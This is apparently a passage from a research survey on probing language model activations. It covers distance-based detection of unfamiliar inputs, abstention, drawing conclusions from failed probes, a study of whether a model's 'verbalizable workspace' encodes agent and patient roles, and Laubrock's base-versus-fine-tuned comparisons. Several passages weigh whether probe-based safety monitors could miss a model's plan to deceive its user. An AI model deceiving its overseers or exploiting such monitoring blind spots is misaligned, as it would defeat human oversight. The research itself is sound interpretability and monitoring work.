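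However, the distance can fail to reveal an inversion that occurs close to familiar statements, as in the earlier example with |t_P| = 1.5. Suppose the activations scatter around their class averages with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. For a familiar statement, D² from its class average is about 4,096, give or take 90. The average true negated statement is only 2 away from the average false affirmative one, which adds 4 to D².

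A threshold that flags 5% of familiar statements would therefore miss nearly all the negated ones, unless the word "not" also causes some other shift in activations, shared by all of them. That shift would need to be about 12 standard deviations long for the threshold to catch half of the negated statements. About 5 standard deviations would be enough if the distance used only 100 directions and the shift lay within them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried such a variant, measuring distance only along the main directions of variation.

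Research on brain recordings also suggests caution, because a distance that works for one kind of change may fail for another, much as a probe does. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) altered such recordings in several ways. Mahalanobis distance detected three of the alterations better than comparable methods did, but it did worse than chance on a fourth, a filter that removes low frequencies.

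Few papers have tested abstention on probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested a geometric rule, instead of Mahalanobis distance, on 21 concepts, most of them related to safety and moderation. The rule abstains on a new concept if no linear combination of known concepts can express it. This avoided some silent failures but lowered the average AUROC on the concepts it accepted. The rule also rejected some concepts that another method transferred successfully. Passing the check does not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

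*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) builds uncertainty into the probe by replacing the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. The method separates uncertainty about an ambiguous case from uncertainty due to a lack of similar training examples, and the paper uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs. None of these studies trained a probe on one sentence construction and checked whether its method flagged another.

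### What abstention costs

The threshold determines how many familiar sentences the system flags by mistake. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes how to set it using only familiar, harmless examples. When applied to distances, the simplest version sets the threshold at the largest distance among these examples. A researcher needs 59 examples to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and 299 to be equally sure that it is at most 1%. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution, so it doesn't limit how many sentences in a new construction the system will miss.

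Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,100 sentences have a new construction, and the distance flags 80 of them along with 5% of the 10,000 familiar ones. Only 80 of the 580 flagged sentences then have the new construction. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) also monitors whole streams of decisions and sets its alarms so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger one. This is better suited to detecting a lasting change in the input than a single odd sentence.

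The system also needs a way to handle the sentences it flags. Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts its probe's confident verdicts unchecked and sends uncertain cases to a language model. It could also send prompts whose activations are far from those in the probe's training data, which would catch some confident errors on new constructions. If this check wrongly flagged 5% of familiar prompts, the share of familiar prompts sent to the language model would rise from about 8% to at most 13%.

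Abstention can also make a reader look more accurate than it is. *SIFT* (2026), a detector of unfaithful reasoning in language models, abstained on 51% of cases. It abstained more often when the chain of reasoning was long, when the language or model changed, and when the final answer was wrong, so the cases it did answer were easier than average. A fair evaluation therefore reports how often each reader abstains on each construction, and compares readers at the same abstention rate.

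## What may be concluded when a reader finds nothing?

A probe trained on active sentences may score 0.50 on passives either because the activations for passives contain no information about who acted on whom, or because that information lies along a direction the probe did not learn. An absence claim is a statement that a model, layer or subspace does not contain some information, based on a reader's failure to find it. A mistaken absence claim can do harm, because a developer who concludes that a model does not represent a plan to deceive has no reason to keep looking for one.

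### Five conclusions from one low score

Suppose a probe is meant to tell whether the doctor is the agent. The table lists five conclusions a researcher might draw from the probe's failure on passives, ordered by how far they go beyond what was measured. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| This reader did not find it | An AUROC, with its interval, on labelled sentences of the construction | "Our linear probe, trained on actives, had an AUROC of 0.50 on passives (95% interval 0.45 to 0.55)." |
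| Readers of this class did not find it at this layer and token | The same result with several seeds, penalties and training samples, and a success of the same class on a construction where it should work | "None of our 35 linear probes trained on actives beat chance on passives at the final token of layer 20, but all of them did on new actives." |
| A refit cannot read it in this construction | Failed refits with linear and nonlinear probes, on enough labelled sentences that adding more does not help | "Linear and neural-network probes trained on 2,000 passives did not read role from other passives at this layer and token, and doubling the training set changed nothing." |
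| The model does not represent it | Failed refits at every layer and token, with varied readers and labels, and wrong answers from the model however the question is put | "We found no sign in any layer that the model represents role in passives, and its answers about them are at chance." |
| The model does not use it | Interventions that remove the information, from one place and from several at once, without changing the model's behaviour, and a known case in which the same interventions do change it | "Removing the role direction from layers 10 to 30 did not change the model's answers about passives, but the same edit changed its answers about actives." |

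All five claims require a score near chance. An AUROC of 0.08 supports none of them, because reversing the probe's predictions would identify the roles very well. The test set must also be large enough to detect moderate success. With 20 sentences of each kind, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would fail to differ significantly from chance more than half the time.

If a probe refitted on passives also fails, that rules out the explanation that the original probe learned a direction from actives that does not work in passives. The result still depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data. It also covers only one layer and one token, and the model may keep the information elsewhere.

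Claims about whether a model uses information require interventions. A model must represent information to use it, but may represent it without using it. A probe score, high or low, therefore cannot show whether the model uses the information.

### Agents and patients in the "verbalizable workspace"

Dawlah and colleagues tested for an absence of this kind in a small part of the residual stream described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). That paper proposes that language models maintain a small set of representations that they can put into words and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

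To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final-layer activation at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over tokens and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Gurnee and colleagues then multiply Jₗ by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for tokens. The product, which they call the Jacobian lens, contains one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "doctor" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "doctor" now or later. The workspace consists of everything that a few of these directions can produce when added together with positive weights. They warn that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely.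 For example, the lens has no direction for a concept whose name takes more than one token.

A safety monitor could list the most active words in the workspace, but this may not be enough, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and only the roles differ. Dawlah and colleagues therefore asked whether the workspace also represents the roles.

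The first linear probe was trained on the workspace part of each sentence's activation, which is the weighted sum of the 16 lens directions that best reconstruct the activation. The second was trained on the full activation, and the third on what remains after subtracting the workspace part. A fourth probe received the activation's projection onto 16 random directions as a control for size. Any 16 directions out of 5,120 leave out most of the activation, so a low score for the workspace part alone could simply reflect how small it is.

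The table shows probe accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B at layer 48 of 64. Chance is 0.50. "Same nouns" means the training and test sentences are about the same pair of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. "New nouns" means the probe was trained on two such pairs and tested on a third.

| Part of the activation | Final token, same nouns | Final token, new nouns | Noun's own token, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
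| Full residual stream | 0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594 |
| Remainder without the workspace | 0.984 | 0.281 | 0.626 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.643 | not reported | 0.713 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.524 |

The main result is in the column for familiar nouns. A probe reads role almost perfectly from the full stream, and subtracting the workspace hardly lowers the score. A probe on the workspace alone does worse than one on 16 random directions. In the two Gemma models, the gap is less than two percentage points, so the workspace there is about as informative as any other small part of the activation.

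Dawlah and colleagues go too far in describing the workspace's score of 0.587 as chance. The test covers 2,400 sentences in 600 families. Even if each family counts as a single observation, the standard error is about 0.02, so the score is more than four standard errors above 0.50. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the workspace contains some role information, but less than a random subspace does.

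The final-token result for new nouns cannot show that role information is absent. The full stream, which contains nearly perfect role information for familiar nouns, scores 0.283, lower than the workspace's 0.320. Because the test fails where the information is known to exist, a failure elsewhere is not evidence that the information is missing. Dawlah and colleagues therefore use familiar nouns for their main test.

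Reading role from new nouns works better at the noun's own token, though the scores look modest. The ceiling there is about 0.75, because when the noun comes first, the model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence. The random subspace scores 0.713, close to that ceiling.

The probe on the full stream scores only 0.594 there, even though the stream contains everything in the random subspace, so missing information cannot explain the lower score. With 5,120 numbers to fit, the probe probably learned details of the training nouns that the 16 random directions mostly leave out. Removing information can therefore raise a probe's score, so the score is a poor measure of how much information is present.

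### How far the controls reach

Some models might store a role and its noun as a product of two vectors, which a linear probe cannot read. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried a quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the activation, and another nonlinear probe. Neither read more from the workspace than from the random subspace. They also tried seven penalties on large weights. The workspace's best score was 0.645, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for the random subspace.

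These controls make a badly chosen probe an unlikely explanation. The checks on other random seeds and layers are weaker than they appear, because the scores reported for Gemma-3-12B are all around 0.32. That matches the final-token test with new nouns, which fails for every part of the activation.

In Dawlah and colleagues' study, the training and test sentences differ only in their nouns. The stimuli cover several constructions, but they report no result for one they left out of the training data. The study therefore doesn't show whether a reader trained on actives would find role in passives, either in the workspace or in the full stream.

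They also tested whether the models use the workspace to work out roles. In each sentence, they zeroed the activation's component along the ten most active lens directions, then asked the model who had treated whom. As a comparison, they asked which person matched a professional description. They measured how much of its preference for the right answer the model lost on each question, then subtracted the loss on the comparison question from the loss on the role question.

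On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the edit at the noun's token lowered accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740. The difference in losses was 0.275, compared with 0.006 after an edit to random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. But a probe on the workspace at the same token scored only 0.510 on new nouns. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the workspace plays no part in working out roles. However, the experiment does not show that the directions store role, since removing them could disturb another step the model needs.

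On Qwen3.6-27B the same edit lowered accuracy only from 0.790 to 0.768, a difference in losses of 0.014. Dawlah and colleagues think the edit really had no effect there, since their method did detect one in Gemma. Yetman cautions that a model may have two sufficient sources of the same information, so that removing either one changes nothing. Likewise, if a grease fire and a lightning strike hit a house at the same time, preventing the fire would not save the house, but the fire is still not harmless. In Qwen the rest of the activation still gives 0.984, so a second source is available. Yetman suggests running the model repeatedly with different parts removed.

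A further experiment pushed activations along a direction fitted to role. This changed the model's answers no more selectively than a push along the direction of a person who was not in the sentence. But the method also failed a check on its strength. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in the workspace should have moved the other person's probability by at least 0.05, but on Qwen the probability moved by only 0.0012. The edit may have been too weak to affect roles even if the workspace carries them.

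### When the model's own answer is wrong

Asking the language model is the obvious way to check whether a failed probe missed something. If the model's answer about who treated whom is correct, it must have computed the roles. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Laubrock (2026) found this in *Represented but misread* by comparing probes with the answers of six open base models, which have only learned to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants.

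Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements about cities from Marks and Tegmark, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He asked each model whether the statement was true or false and took the log probability of "True" minus that of "False" as its score. To summarise the scores he used d′ (d-prime), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Perfect order would give infinity, so Laubrock caps the AUROC just below 1, which makes 4.54 the highest possible value here. Chance gives 0, and a negative value means that the false statements tend to score higher than the true ones.

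| d′ on negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus, fine-tuned | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on plain statements | −1.43 | 3.05 | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| The model's own answers | −0.88 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |

The base version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, tends to score false statements higher than true ones. Its d′ of −0.88 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.27, so the true statement gets the higher score in only 27 of 100 random pairs. When the statement comes before the question, d′ falls to −2.13, an AUROC of about 0.07. This inversion doesn't show in the model's accuracy, because it answers "False" to almost everything and is right about half the time. A probe on the same model's activations separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

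The probe trained on plain statements fails in the same direction as the model's answers. Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers depended on whether the city and the country belong together, which is what this probe detects, but did not test this statement by statement. OLMo 2 fits the suggestion less well, since its answers are weakly right while the probe is clearly inverted. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the negated statements perfectly, so the problem does not affect every base model.

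A researcher who first checks the model's answers and drops the constructions it gets wrong could discard cases where the activations contain the information a probe needs. For example, Apertus would fail this check on negation, even though a refit probe succeeds.

The title *Represented but misread* claims more than the perfect probe score can support. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe trained on this set can score perfectly by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the result. In Bürger and colleagues' two-direction equation, it learns t_G − t_P, just as a probe trained on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. The score shows that the activations contain enough information to judge these statements. Laubrock concludes that the model has also combined the fact with the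 negation, but supporting that conclusion would require a single probe that works on both plain and negated statements.

Swapping activations between the base model and its fine-tuned version gives better evidence of what the base model had computed. When Laubrock gave the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the statement, it still answered almost perfectly, so the base model had encoded everything about the statement that a correct answer requires. He also replaced the base model's layer 16 activations at the tokens after the statement with those of the fine-tuned model. This raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in that test. The base model's later layers could therefore produce the right answer when given the right input, and the fault lay in the processing between the statement and the answer.

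Information can move from some tokens to others within a few layers. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 but none of it from layer 20 onwards. By then, the tokens after the statement carried the information. An intervention on the statement's tokens at layer 20 would have found no effect, even though those tokens mattered at layer 12. The edit to Qwen's workspace was made at one layer, three quarters of the way through the network, so it could have missed an effect for the same reason.

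Whether the base version of Apertus "represents" the truth of these statements also depends on how the word is defined. Its activations carry the information, but its answers don't reflect it, so the model does not meet all four of Yetman's conditions for this task. But Yetman takes no position on whether the conditions are necessary, so failing them does not prove that the model lacks a representation.

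### Can repeated failure show an absence?

In Yetman's view, one failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, but if every probe researchers try fails, that is strong evidence, though later findings could overturn it. A single failure shows little because researchers prefer simple probes, whose success suggests that the language model's later layers could read the information too. Those layers may also be able to read information that a simple probe misses. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can, but may also manage where the child gets stuck.

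Early work on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the moves of a board game, shows how a probe's failure can mislead. Li and colleagues tried to read from the model's activations whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues then labelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, and a linear probe worked. When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The first linear probes had failed because of the labels, and trying more seeds or layers might never have revealed this.

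Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a limit on all such evidence. Let φ(s) be the model's activation for a sentence s, and p the function that the probe computes. If two sentences have the same activation, the probe must give them the same output:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies p(φ(s₁)) = p(φ(s₂)).

If a probe gives different outputs for two sentences, their activations must differ. But some probes give the same output for different activations, and equal outputs from such a probe don't show whether the model distinguishes the sentences. Equal outputs show that a distinction is absent from the probe's input only where different activations always get different outputs.

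A linear probe discards nearly everything in a model's activations. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, it measures only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers can add probes, but Mahran shows that another one helps only if it distinguishes at least one pair of activations that all the existing probes fail to distinguish.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mahran rules out proof of absence, while Yetman claims only evidence of it, which later findings could overturn. They also address different questions. Mahran asks whether a system distinguishes two particular inputs, and leaves open how the results apply when distinctions are noisy or a matter of degree. The final-token activations of "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" almost certainly differ in some way, but a researcher looking for role wants to know whether hundreds of such pairs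 differ in the same way, so that a reader can use the difference on new sentences.

Mahran's result about added observers affects how much evidence repeated failure provides. Suppose the information is equally likely to be present or absent, and each probe would find it 80% of the time if it were present. If four probes fail independently, the chance that the information is present falls to about 0.2%. If the probes share a blind spot and always succeed or fail together, four failures count as one, and the chance is still 17%. Four linear probes that differ only in their random seeds are close to the second case. A nonlinear probe, a different way of labelling the property or a swap of activations between models adds more evidence.

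Very different kinds of readers can fail in the same way. In the base version of Apertus, a probe trained on plain statements and the model's own answers both get negated statements backwards. The refit shows that the information was there, but a researcher with only the first two results might take their agreement as confirmation that it wasn't. Yetman suggests that a model on which every probe fails is probably relying on something like a look-up table. The strength of that inference depends on how varied the probes are.

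Whether a reader has found nothing also depends on how little information counts as none. Yetman's first condition requires only that the activation and the property have mutual information above zero, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The workspace in Qwen3.6-27B meets this condition for role, since an accuracy of 0.587 is better than chance, but a monitor that is wrong about 41% of sentences would be of little use. A claim that information is absent is easier to check if it includes a threshold, such as "no probe exceeded 60% accuracy".

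Sometimes we can prove from the architecture alone, without a probe, that information is absent. The activations at "doctor" are identical in active and passive sentences that begin with "The doctor", so no reader of that token can tell whether the doctor is acting or being acted on, however complex the reader is or however much data it trains on. This proves an absence only at that token, and the activations do contain this information by the end of the sentence.
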